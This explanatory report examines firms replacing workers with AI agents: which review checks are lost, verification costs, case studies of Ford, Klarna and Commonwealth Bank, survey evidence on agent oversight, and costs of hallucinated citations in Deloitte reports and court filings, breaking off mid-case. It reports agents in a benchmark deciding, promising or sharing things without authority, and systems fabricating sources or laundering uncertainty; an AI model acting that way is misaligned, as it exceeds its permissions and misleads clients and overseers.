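# Replacing workers with AI: how firms check its work, what unchecked errors cost, and who answers for them

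## What checking is lost when AI takes over a job

Firms are replacing employees by giving their work to AI systems and then cutting their posts or not refilling them. The work often goes to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as files, email or databases, without a person directing each step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, describes an agent as running in a loop. A large language model, the kind of AI that produces text, plans a step. The software around it turns the plan into an action, such as a search or a message. The outcome goes back into the model, which plans the next step. An agent told to write a report can therefore look up figures, fill in a spreadsheet, draft the text and email it before anyone has read any of it.

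A deployer is a firm that uses an AI system in its business, as distinct from the company that built it. When a deployer cuts a post, it may also lose the checking that came with the job. Some of that checking is set out in written procedures, but some is just a worker noticing that a number looks odd. Because nobody wrote that part down, the firm is unlikely to notice it is gone until something goes wrong.

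### The checks around an analyst's report

An analyst at a consulting firm might draft a report for a client on whether to open a warehouse in a new region. She looks up rents and freight volumes, sees that one figure is ten times last year's, and goes back to the source. If she can't settle a point, she tells her senior or adds a caveat to the report. As Kolt explains in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the American common law of agency similarly requires anyone who acts on another's behalf to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that matter to the task, and to admit breaches of duty.

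Other people then look at the draft. The *AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's guide to checking analysis, sets out four roles that fit a consulting firm well enough. The commissioner asks for the work and accepts it as fit for use. The analyst does the work and runs her own checks. An assurer reviews those checks, adds more where needed and reports errors back. An approver scrutinises what both have done and signs it off. On a small job one person may hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. How much checking a report gets depends on the stakes, the complexity of the work and the novelty of the method.

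Other checks limit what the analyst can do, whatever she writes. Under separation of duties, no one can both start and approve a consequential action, so if she orders an expensive dataset, someone else approves the invoice. A spending limit caps what she can order. If the report contains a property valuation, it may need the signature of a licensed valuer, who can lose the licence. The analyst can also lose her job.

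### What happens to each check when an AI agent drafts

| Check | With an AI agent as drafter | What rebuilding it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's own doubts | Mostly gone | Rules that demand sources and send doubtful output to a person |
| A senior's review | Survives if the firm keeps the senior | Time, evidence and authority for the reviewer |
| Separation of duties | Carries over | Different people to configure the system and approve its output |
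| Spending limits | Carry over | Permissions that the software enforces |
| Professional licence | No equivalent for the system | A licensed person who examines the work and signs |
| Threat of dismissal | No equivalent for the system | A named person who answers for the work |

Separation of duties and spending limits are the easiest checks to keep when AI takes over a job. Reid and colleagues list minimal permissions, separated duties and audit trails among the practices that organisations can extend to AI agents without reinventing them. Record-keeping may even improve because, as Kolt notes, developers can design agents to produce detailed records of their activities automatically.

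A firm can still lose separation of duties without deciding to drop it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that the system that carried out an action may also generate the explanation and validation for it. A consulting firm that asks its AI agent to confirm its own figures has made the agent both analyst and assurer, the one combination that the government guidance rules out in all cases.

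A senior may still review the work after AI replaces the analyst, but the review can lose much of its value because the senior can no longer ask the person who looked up a figure where it came from. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on AI agents in smaller companies, lists what a reviewer of AI work needs from the organisation: time, criteria, access to the evidence, training, and authority to reject or correct the output. Without these, the reviewer is "formally responsible but practically powerless".

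Dismissal and licensing have no equivalent for an AI agent, which has no salary, career or reputation to lose. Kolt argues that giving it such interests would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to control. How much the firm loses is debatable. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025), an economic model of which workers a manager would replace, assumes that people may shirk and AI never does. On that assumption, a firm loses nothing by giving up the threat of dismissal if the threat's only purpose is to prevent shirking. Kolt's analysis partly supports this view, since harm from AI agents often comes from a lack of competence, which threats cannot fix.

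But "never shirks" is an assumption of the model, and it covers effort only. The threat of dismissal also means that somebody close to the work has a personal reason to care whether it is right (and sometimes, admittedly, a reason to hide that it is wrong). A firm can withdraw a bad system much as it can dismiss a bad analyst. It cannot make the system careful in advance by letting that prospect hang over it. The nearest substitute is an accountable owner, a named person in the firm who answers for the AI system's work and can stop it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) adds a condition: the people who carry responsibility must have both something to lose and real discretion. An owner who can take the blame but cannot change anything does not restore the check. (Who is liable in law is a separate matter.)

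### Assistance, supervised replacement and unsupervised automation

When an agent drafts the work, the effect on checking depends on who still looks at the draft. There are three degrees of review.

When an analyst uses AI as an assistant, to find sources or tighten her prose, she is still the author and every check around her remains in place. But her own checking may weaken because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

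AI can replace a worker under supervision. The agent writes the reports, and people check them through review before release or a sampling audit. In review before release, a person checks a piece of work before the firm sends, files, pays or publishes it. In a sampling audit, a person checks a random share of finished work to estimate the error rate. A sampling audit is cheaper, but it will not stop a particular bad report from reaching the client. Shi and DiFranzo argue that actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a payment or a message, have to be checked beforehand.

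The last degree is unsupervised automation, in which AI work takes effect without a person or an independent check examining it beforehand or sampling it afterwards. Work that is logged is still unsupervised if nobody reads the log.

These degrees are hard to tell apart in practice, and firms can misjudge which one applies to them. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from an American group of accounting and auditing associations, distinguishes two ways of approving a bookkeeping entry that an AI system has matched to its documents. The firm is relying on the AI if a manager looks only at the AI's output, but not if someone redoes the match, for every item or for a sample. By that test, a senior employee who reads an AI-drafted report for sense and tone but never opens a source is relying on the AI, even if the sign-off sheet records the report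 as checked.

Job titles are a poor guide too. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee (2026) interviewed sixteen workers in healthcare, finance and management and found that AI assisted workers in some settings, while in others it made the decisions or directed the work. Workers could end up responsible for outcomes that the AI system now had authority over. Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they show that "a person is involved" describes very different arrangements.

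What pushes firms from one degree to the next is largely verification cost, the time and money needed to establish whether a piece of work is right. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give it a formula:

cost to verify = w(S) × t ÷ S

Here t is the time until it becomes clear whether the work is right, S is the checker's experience, and w(S) is the pay for that experience. For a misspelt name in the warehouse report, t is a few seconds. For the forecast of freight demand it is years, and in the paper this wait is a cost because someone remains responsible for the forecast throughout. Experience shortens the check, since an expert can often judge a forecast without waiting for the outcome, but it also raises the checker's pay. If pay rises exactly in step with experience, the two effects cancel; if it rises faster, the expert's check costs more even though it takes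 less time.

In the same model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of checking stays tied to human hours. Drafts therefore get cheaper much faster than checks do. This result is theoretical and applies only to checks that need human judgment. If software can run a check, such as confirming that a cited page exists, Catalini and colleagues count it among the tasks machines can do.

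### How AI errors differ from human ones

The checks on the analyst's work developed in response to human mistakes. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that human errors tend to cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, get worse with fatigue, and often come with an admission of not knowing. A senior uses these patterns, perhaps without thinking about it. If the analyst is weak on tax, the senior reads the tax pages twice and skims the rest. According to Schneier and Sanders, language models' errors don't cluster this way and are worded as confidently as correct answers. A senior reviewing a model's work therefore can't safely skim the pages that an analyst would probably have got right.

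Their essay dates from January 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. They concede that some of the oddities look rather human, since small changes in the wording of a question sway survey respondents as well as language models. But in August 2026 Reid and colleagues wrote that these systems are still unreliable because they fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, are sensitive to wording and misstate their confidence.

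The best-known fault is hallucination, false content that an AI system presents as fact, such as a source that does not exist. A hallucination is often also a silent error, one that produces no warning and leaves the work looking finished. Silent errors can also occur without invented content. For example, COSO notes that a small mistake in how a system maps data from one format to another can corrupt a large dataset. COSO generally advises treating AI output as a set of claims that need validating.

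Errors that raise no alarm are harder to see in good prose. A human draft tends to show its weak spots through a gap, a clumsy paragraph, or a margin note to check something. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "uncertainty laundering" for a system turning weakly supported material into a polished document that no longer shows the original uncertainty. It also describes a related problem, in which citing a real document lends authority to a conclusion that the document's text does not support. A reviewer who confirms only that the source exists will miss this error.

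Instructing the agent to flag its doubts may not be enough. Kolt explains that the duty of disclosure is hard to transfer to AI because it covers what an agent knows or should know, and it is still an open scientific question how to establish what an AI system "knows" and whether its statements reflect that accurately. COSO suggests rules that require extra review or block an action when the system's confidence falls below a set level. Such a rule depends on the accuracy of the confidence score, so the firm has to test the score before trusting it.

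Ten analysts tend to make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch what one of them missed. Reid and colleagues note that if a firm runs many copies of one agent, a single flaw can appear identically in all of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's 2021 theoretical argument that when institutions all use the same model, their errors coincide and the benefit of having several decision-makers disappears. Language models vary their output from run to run, so a firm's reports may repeat a tendency, such as misreading one kind of table, rather than the same wrong sentence, but the harm still accumulates in one direction.

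Uniformity also has advantages. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which discusses decisions such as hiring and lending, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) observe that algorithms promise more consistency than idiosyncratic human judgment, and they doubt part of the case against using one algorithm everywhere. Uniformity can also make faults in a firm's documents easier to find and fix. A fault that recurs in thousands of reports is likely to turn up as long as someone checks a modest sample, and the firm can then correct it once, at the source.

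### The fair comparison

Human analysts also misread tables, and the senior staff who review their work miss some mistakes, so it would make no sense to reject an AI agent just because it makes errors. The fair comparison is with the error rate and cost of the people it replaces, working under the checks they actually had.

A firm comparing an AI agent with human workers has to compare the whole process behind what the client receives, including the checking. For each process, it needs to know which errors reach the client, what each of them costs, and what the checking costs. Comparing the agent's raw draft with a report that a senior colleague has already corrected is biased toward the humans. Comparing raw drafts from both is biased toward the agent if the firm also plans to cut the senior colleague.

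*CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office work, offers a model for part of this. Professionals did a subset of the tasks in the agent's place and were graded the same way. The average agent outscored them on technical points and on most organisational ones. Its lead on discretion and fairness was too small to distinguish from zero, and agents often decided, promised or shared things without the authority to do so. Most of the professionals' workdays included an AI assistant, so the baseline was largely people working with AI. A firm whose analysts already use such tools should likewise measure them working with those tools.

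A single average would have hidden that pattern, which matters because some errors do much more harm than others. A wrong postcode in the warehouse report calls for an apology, while an unauthorised promise to the client may lose the firm the contract. Even when two processes have the same error rate, one may make errors scattered across many unrelated reports while the other repeats an error in every report of a certain type. To compare the AI with its human process, the firm has to collect figures on the human process while the analysts and their reviewers are still there.

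## How often firms replace workers with AI and leave its work unchecked

News stories about AI replacing workers often treat three separate claims as one: that a firm cut jobs because of AI, that it later regretted the cuts, and that no one checked the AI's work. A firm can cut half a department and still have people check every document the AI produces. It can also leave AI output unchecked without cutting anyone, or regret cuts only because the remaining staff can't answer all the calls.

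The evidence for the first claim includes surveys and counts. The evidence for the second is mainly a few well-known cases, and the evidence for the third is indirect.

### Posts cut because of AI

The consulting firm McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI, surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 14% of respondents whose organisations use AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year. In the previous year's survey, 32% had expected such a decline. Two-thirds of the 2026 respondents reported little or no change. The 552 people who took part in both years show the same gap between forecast and outcome, so a change in who answered doesn't explain it.

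The 14% is a share of respondents, not of firms or jobs. Of the 1,490 respondents who used AI in their own work, 654 held top posts such as chief executive. The smallest decline on the answer scale was 3–10% of employees, so someone at a large bank that had cut a few dozen posts would presumably have answered "little or no change". The question also covered the workforce as a whole, so a firm that replaced its service staff but hired as many engineers would show no decline.

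Over the coming year, 39% of respondents expect AI to shrink their workforce. Last year's forecast was more than double the outcome, so this one may also be too high. But at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announced job cuts by the reason employers give. *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires* (Tilo, 2026) reports the firm's finding that US employers had cited AI for 116,175 cuts in 2026 as of early September. This count can be too high because employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since it sounds better than falling sales. It can also be too low because it misses firms that stop refilling posts when people leave.

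### Three firms that changed course

Three firms come up again and again as proof that replacing workers with AI fails. They support different claims.

| Firm | Did it cut posts because of AI? | What did it regret? | Did the AI's work go unchecked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Its own statements do not show this | Relying too much on automated quality tools | Not on the assembly line, where operators act on alerts; unclear for the design tools |
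| Klarna | Yes, by not refilling posts and using fewer contractors | Putting cost ahead of service quality | Unclear; customers could reach a person |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | It announced 45 cuts, then withdrew them | Misjudging how many staff it needed | Unclear; the failure was in staffing |

### Ford's veteran engineers

In the popular version of the Ford story, Ford fired engineers, gave their work to AI and then had to rehire them. *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (Bradley, 2026) tells it roughly that way. So does a summary labelled "AI generated" in OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents.

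Ford's own statements describe something narrower. Ford (2026) wrote in June that it had hired roughly 300 veteran engineers to bring specialised knowledge into vehicle design early on, and did not mention AI taking anyone's job. On a call with reporters that month, covered in TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra said Ford "had been relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, the head of vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and giving it the company's design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product.

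Accounts differ on where the engineers came from. TTNews reports 350 over three years, many of them former employees and others from suppliers. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, quotes a spokesperson who said Ford had "hired" more than 350 specialists. A few days later, Ford told the car site Motor1 that it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent", according to the statement reproduced in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*.

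Ford relied too heavily on automated tools, paid too little attention to what its experienced engineers knew, and brought some of them back. This doesn't show that AI had taken their jobs. Engineers also leave carmakers to retire or to work for suppliers, and Ford doesn't say in any of these statements that it cut their posts because of AI.

In one of the systems that Ford describes, AI checks the work of people and machines, and a person decides what to do about each alert. Smartphones mounted on the assembly line check hose and electrical connections. When the system finds a fault, it alerts an operator, who corrects it before the part moves on. Rogelberg reports that Ford runs this system in 33 plants with more than 1,000 cameras. The weak point would be a fault that the cameras miss, because no alert goes out. Ford's statements leave open whether anyone samples the connections that the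 cameras have passed.

The tools Poon described are used at the design stage, and Ford has said less about who checked their output before the veteran engineers arrived. Ford kept the AI tools, but the veterans have reprogrammed some of them and now run mandatory weekly design reviews.

The cost of the mistake is harder to determine because Ford has not linked any particular recall to an AI tool in its statements. Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, according to Rogelberg, and in 2025 the company set a record for the most recalls by a carmaker in a single year. But Galhotra calls recalls a lagging indicator, since they often involve vehicles that Ford designed years earlier.

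Ford's recovery also has several possible causes. In 2026 Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality, which covers the first three months of ownership. By then it had also merged its engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality teams and replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas. The largest gain was in infotainment, which Ford credits to better software. The veteran engineers may well have helped a great deal, but the ranking doesn't measure their contribution.

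### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a customer service chatbot built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024, and said that year that the chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, appeared to change his mind. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reports an interview in which he said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality".

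Klarna's headcount fell from about 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*. Its CEO, Siemiatkowski, has since said that nobody at Klarna lost their job to AI. *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) reports his explanation that the company bought less outsourced service and didn't replace people who left. But Customer Experience Dive (2025) wrote that Klarna had laid off workers when it brought in the AI agent.

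Siemiatkowski's version is arithmetically possible. He said on a podcast covered by Fortune (2026) that about 20% of Klarna's employees leave each year. At that rate, with no hiring, 5,527 people would become about 2,830 after three years, close to the reported figure. An unfilled post still counts as a replacement if AI now does the work. Klarna's headcount also excludes any jobs lost by its outsourced agents, who worked for other companies.

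Klarna's customers could always turn to a person instead of the AI, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* mentions "the few thousand human agents" to whom Klarna was still outsourcing work in 2025. Access to a person is a useful safeguard, but unlike a review of the chatbot's answers, it depends on the customer noticing that something is wrong. A customer who believes the chatbot when it gives the wrong payment date has no reason to ask for a person.

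The evidence that Klarna's service got worse is mainly Siemiatkowski's own judgment. He gave no error rate, and "lower quality" could mean, among other things, that the chatbot couldn't answer questions or that it answered them wrongly. Klarna's statements do not distinguish between the two, though wrong answers do more damage. OODA Loop reports an example of the first from Klarna's initial pilot, when the chatbot couldn't tell people why Klarna had turned them down for certain services.

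The reversal was also smaller than the headlines suggested. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna still had a policy of not replacing employees who leave, except for hiring freelance service agents. Siemiatkowski hoped these remote workers would eventually replace the outsourced agents, which would leave the AI's role unchanged. By February 2026 he was describing a two-tier service, in which AI handles basic requests and people serve customers who want human contact.

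Meanwhile the AI took on more work. Siemiatkowski said on an earnings call in late 2025 that it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. He also expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030. By the company's own figures, the replacement has largely held up, with a correction at the expensive end of the service.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

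In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service roles after introducing an AI voice bot for simple enquiries. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. The bank withdrew the cuts the following month.

The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were rising and that Commonwealth Bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, for refusing to be open about call volumes. A bank spokesperson then told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that the bank had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles "were not redundant". The bank apologised and let staff keep their jobs, move elsewhere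 in the bank or leave with a payment.

The bank and the union may both have been right about the calls, because a bot can spare staff 2,000 calls a week while call volume keeps growing for other reasons. The bank may have misforecast its workload, since the union says management admitted it hadn't properly considered that an increase in calls would last for several months.

It is unclear from the bank's statement whether the bot gave customers wrong answers, and neither side described how the bank checked them. The case is good evidence that the bank regretted its decision, but it provides almost no evidence about unchecked AI work. The cuts affected only about 2% of the bank's contact-centre staff, which Information Age puts at 2,400. The failure came to light because employees could see the queue of calls and had a union that would dispute the bank's figures. Employees would have no such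 queue to alert them to a wrong figure in a document.

### How common regret is

Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, and these three are an unusual sample because the press is more likely to report a reversal than a replacement that works for years. Details also change as the cases are retold. Information Age, for example, lists Klarna among companies that rehired workers they had laid off, which conflicts with Siemiatkowski's account of how the company shrank.

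Tilo reports that the research firm Gartner predicts employers will need to rehire 30% of the workers they lay off because of AI by 2029, often at a much higher cost.

Even accurate figures on rehiring would be an imperfect guide to whether AI did the work badly. Commonwealth Bank kept its staff because the phones were busy. A firm might also rehire because it is growing, or because it has lost people who knew how a system worked. A firm that never rehires may not have found the AI's errors yet.

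Evidence that replacements succeed has a similar weakness. Klarna reports savings and volume, and the developers of AI agents report speed and productivity. These are real benefits, and some firms will rightly accept slightly worse service for a much lower cost. But without error rates for both the old and new processes, neither the successes nor the reversals show how often the AI was wrong.

### How closely people watch AI agents

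The most detailed evidence on checking comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed 306 people who build them. Their main results concern the 86 survey responses about systems already in production or in a pilot. Some of these systems served over a million people a day.

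Most developers gave their agents limited freedom. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, including 47% who said it ran fewer than five. A step is one action, such as a search or a database call. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment where automated tests had to pass before anything took effect.

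A limit on how many steps an AI agent can take before a person can intervene is a poor measure of checking, because it doesn't show what that person looks at. An agent can draft and send a misleading email in three steps, while one that takes fifty steps to build a spreadsheet may then hand it to an accountant who goes through every formula.

Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of the deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". Only 31 respondents answered this question, so 74% means 23 systems. Even if those 31 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 57% to 86%. The word "primarily" is also too strong, because respondents could choose several methods and the figure counts any use of human evaluation. About half (52%) used another AI model to judge outputs, and 42% used fixed rules.

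Human evaluation also covered two activities. In some interview cases, experts judged sample answers while the team was still building the system. In others, they approved the agent's suggestions in daily use, as when engineers decided whether to carry out a repair it recommended. Only the second is review of the agent's work before release. A team that had experts test its agent thoroughly during development, then let it run without review, could still truthfully report using human evaluation.

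The interviews include examples of careful supervision. Some agents could only read data, so they wrote bug reports for engineers instead of making changes. Teams that used a second AI model to score answers sent the low-scoring ones to experts and also checked a random share of the high-scoring ones. This combines selective review, in which people see only the riskiest cases, with a sampling audit. The audit matters because the second model may give a wrong answer a high score, and only the random sample would reveal the error.

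Findings from these teams may not hold for others. Pan and colleagues recruited them through their own professional networks, an online course and events for people who build agents, and they warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Developers with practices they wanted to hide were presumably less willing to take part. The respondents were also the people who built the systems, and they may not know whether a client's reviewer opens the sources or just clicks "approve".

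Most of these agents did not replace workers either. Just over half served the firm's own employees, and even those facing customers typically supported experts, who still did the final check. The study is therefore strong evidence that firms did not generally leave agents' work unchecked, at least in 2025, but it provides little evidence about firms that cut the jobs of the people who would have done the checking.

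McKinsey's survey comes closer to the right population, though its question about checking is indirect. McKinsey asked whether an organisation had determined "how and when model outputs need a human in the loop", for example to validate their accuracy. The 92 respondents who reported the largest financial gains from AI were more likely than the others to follow this and similar practices. But an organisation could answer yes after deciding that most outputs need no validation. The question also measures only whether a policy exists, not whether staff follow it.

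### What share of AI work is unsupervised

Neither survey collected records of whether anyone checked each piece of work, before or after it took effect. Researchers would need such records to establish how common unsupervised automation is.

The existing figures can't be combined to estimate how often firms both replace workers with AI and leave its work unchecked. 14% of McKinsey's respondents saw AI shrink their workforce, and 26% of the agents in the other study had no human evaluation, but these figures describe different populations. Multiplying them, which gives a little under 4%, also assumes that firms which cut posts check their AI's work as often as everyone else. They may check less, because the people who did the checking have gone, or more, because the stakes are higher.

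The 26% represents the eight of 31 systems without human evaluation, and it doesn't measure how many worked unsupervised. Some or all of those eight may have had independent checks by software, such as tests that code has to pass before anyone can use it. Some of the other 23 may have had human evaluation only during development. The number of unsupervised systems could therefore be anywhere from zero to well above eight.

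Surveys of employees who admit to using AI output without checking it wouldn't show how often firms replace workers with AI and leave its work unchecked. Those employees still have their jobs, so their answers measure careless use of an AI assistant, and a colleague may check the work later. A list of known failures wouldn't show it either. Some consultancies have delivered faulty reports to clients, which proves that errors get past whatever checks exist, but nobody knows how many other reports went out the same way and happened to be right.

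The first of the three claims is therefore the best supported. By mid-2026, about one in seven respondents at organisations using AI said it had caused some decline in their workforce, far fewer than had expected one. Some firms have regretted replacing workers, but the share is unknown. The evidence doesn't support any estimate, high or low, of the percentage of firms that leave AI's work unchecked, so it can't show that most have stopped checking. Nor does the caution of developers in 2025 prove that firms which cut staff are still checking.

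An individual firm can measure its own review rate, the share of AI outputs that a person checks, much more easily than a researcher can. It can count how many pieces of work its AI produced last month and how many of them a person opened, corrected or rejected before release. If it can't produce those numbers, it doesn't know its review rate.

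## What errors in AI-written documents have cost

The best records of what AI errors cost come from consulting reports and court filings, whose readers have a reason to check them. An academic may know that a cited book doesn't exist, and a lawyer wants to find errors in the other side's brief. Courts also publish their orders, often with exact sums. A mistake in an internal forecast or a contract summary may cost a firm just as much, but it rarely leaves a public record.

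### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025 the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte wrote a 237-page report on welfare for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, for a fee of A$440,000 (about US$290,000). The department published the report, dated 4 July, on its website that month. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and attributed an invented quote to a federal court judge.

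Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors by reading the report. One passage credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book outside her field that Rudge had never heard of. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, quotes him as saying "it was either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". Rudge alerted journalists, and the Australian Financial Review reported the errors in late August.

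Deloitte's corrected version is dated 26 September, and the department posted it on 3 October. In it, Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. The disclosure came about five weeks after the press reports. Deloitte also removed the invented quotations and the references to nonexistent reports.

Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. Paoli doesn't give the amount. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, said the firm should return the whole fee.

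Deloitte wrote in a note in the corrected report that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations" (Willison, 2025, *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI*). This could be true, since a consultant's findings may rest on interviews and the client's own records, with academic papers added as background. In that case, the government paid for references that supported none of the findings. But if some findings did depend on the invented papers, deleting the papers leaves those findings without support. Readers can't tell from the note which findings, if any, depended on those papers.

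The errors show that nobody opened every reference before Deloitte's report went out. The department, which was the client, also missed them when it accepted the report. None of this shows that Deloitte had replaced anyone with AI.

### Paid reports and marketing reports

A second Deloitte report cost its client far more. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page health staffing plan, which it released in May 2025. In November, the local news outlet The Independent published an investigation, *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, which found that the plan cited papers that don't exist. Some were credited to real researchers who said they had never worked together.

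These references were harder to dismiss as background. Deloitte had used invented papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). Deloitte Canada nevertheless stood by its recommendations. It said that AI had not written the report and that staff had used AI selectively "to support a small number of research citations". If so, staff used an AI assistant and failed to check what it gave them.

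By late November 2025 neither Deloitte nor the province had announced a refund. According to Canadian Accountant, the province's procurement agency added provisions on AI risk to its contract templates on 2 December, ten days after the first story. Brake (2026) reported in August that the provincial accounting regulator cannot investigate Deloitte Inc., the legal entity that produced the report.

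Two cases that came to light in 2026 involved reports that consulting firms had published on their own behalf. In June, KPMG withdrew *Redefining excellence in the age of agentic AI*, which it had published the previous October. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what KPMG had written about their use of AI (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and so has a commercial interest in finding such cases, attributed the errors to hallucination. The evidence of errors doesn't depend on GPTZero, though, since the four organisations presumably know what AI they use.

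In a similar case, PwC published reports that contained AI hallucinations. The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) says the reports were designed to bring in consulting work for PwC's partners in the Middle East.

Only a client who has paid a fee can get a refund. When a firm's marketing report turns out to be wrong, the firm loses the money it spent on the report and perhaps some of the sales it hoped for. It may also annoy the organisations it wrote about, which could be current or potential clients. In the coverage of these cases, neither KPMG nor PwC has put a figure on such losses.

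Errors also lasted for very different lengths of time. Journalists exposed those in the Australian report in under two months and those in the Newfoundland report after about six months. KPMG's report stayed up for about eight months. Anyone could have relied on the reports during that time. If a health official chose a staffing policy because of an invented study, the policy could easily cost more than the consultant's fee, and no refund would cover that money.

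### What the count of court cases measures

The typical AI error in court filings is a citation of a case that doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of judges' decisions responding to such errors. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 decisions in it as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. A lawyer in a listed case was not necessarily punished, since a decision can qualify even if the judge only issued a warning. The database also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

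By Vaquill AI's count, 885 of the American entries involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries record a professional sanction.

The total has roughly tripled in under ten months. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712 at the end of December, and Charlotin's page listed 1,455 on 17 May. It grew by about five entries a day both up to May and from May to October, though these rates depend on when Charlotin adds decisions, which may be some time after the court issues them.

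Lawyers do appear more often than before. Vaquill AI counted 207 American decisions involving lawyers from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 10 October. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* also shows a faster pace, with 367 federal cases with AI-related errors in all of 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026.

The database includes only errors that somebody noticed and a judge then wrote about, so none of these numbers is an error rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with AI, and how many of those contained a false citation. The count could rise because more people used AI, even if the AI made fewer mistakes per filing, or because lawyers checked their opponents' citations more often.

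### Which lawyers appear in the database

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn looked up the lawyers behind 114 American cases that Charlotin had recorded up to early October 2025. The paper excludes people representing themselves and counts 129 firms and government offices, since some cases involved more than one. Half (65) were lawyers practising alone, 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two had more than 1,000 lawyers.

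Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small practices, so small firms would make up much of any such list even if they were no more careless than large ones. A fair comparison would divide the number of cases at firms of each size by the number of filings those firms wrote with AI, which nobody knows.

Even before AI arrived, a lawyer who practised alone had no senior to review a brief and often no assistant to look up the citations. A larger firm that gives its research to AI and cuts the junior lawyers who used to do it may end up in a similar position, with one busy person signing work that nobody else has examined.

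The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases. Half of those involved a version of ChatGPT, but some involved paid specialist tools from the legal publishers Westlaw and LexisNexis.

### Couvrette v. Wisnovsky

The most expensive American case in the database began as a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Joanne Couvrette sued two of her brothers, and a California lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, represented her side for free. In early 2025 he filed three briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and included eight invented quotations attributed to real sources. The brothers' lawyers pointed out two of the fake cases in April, but the brief Brigandi filed in May contained six new ones.

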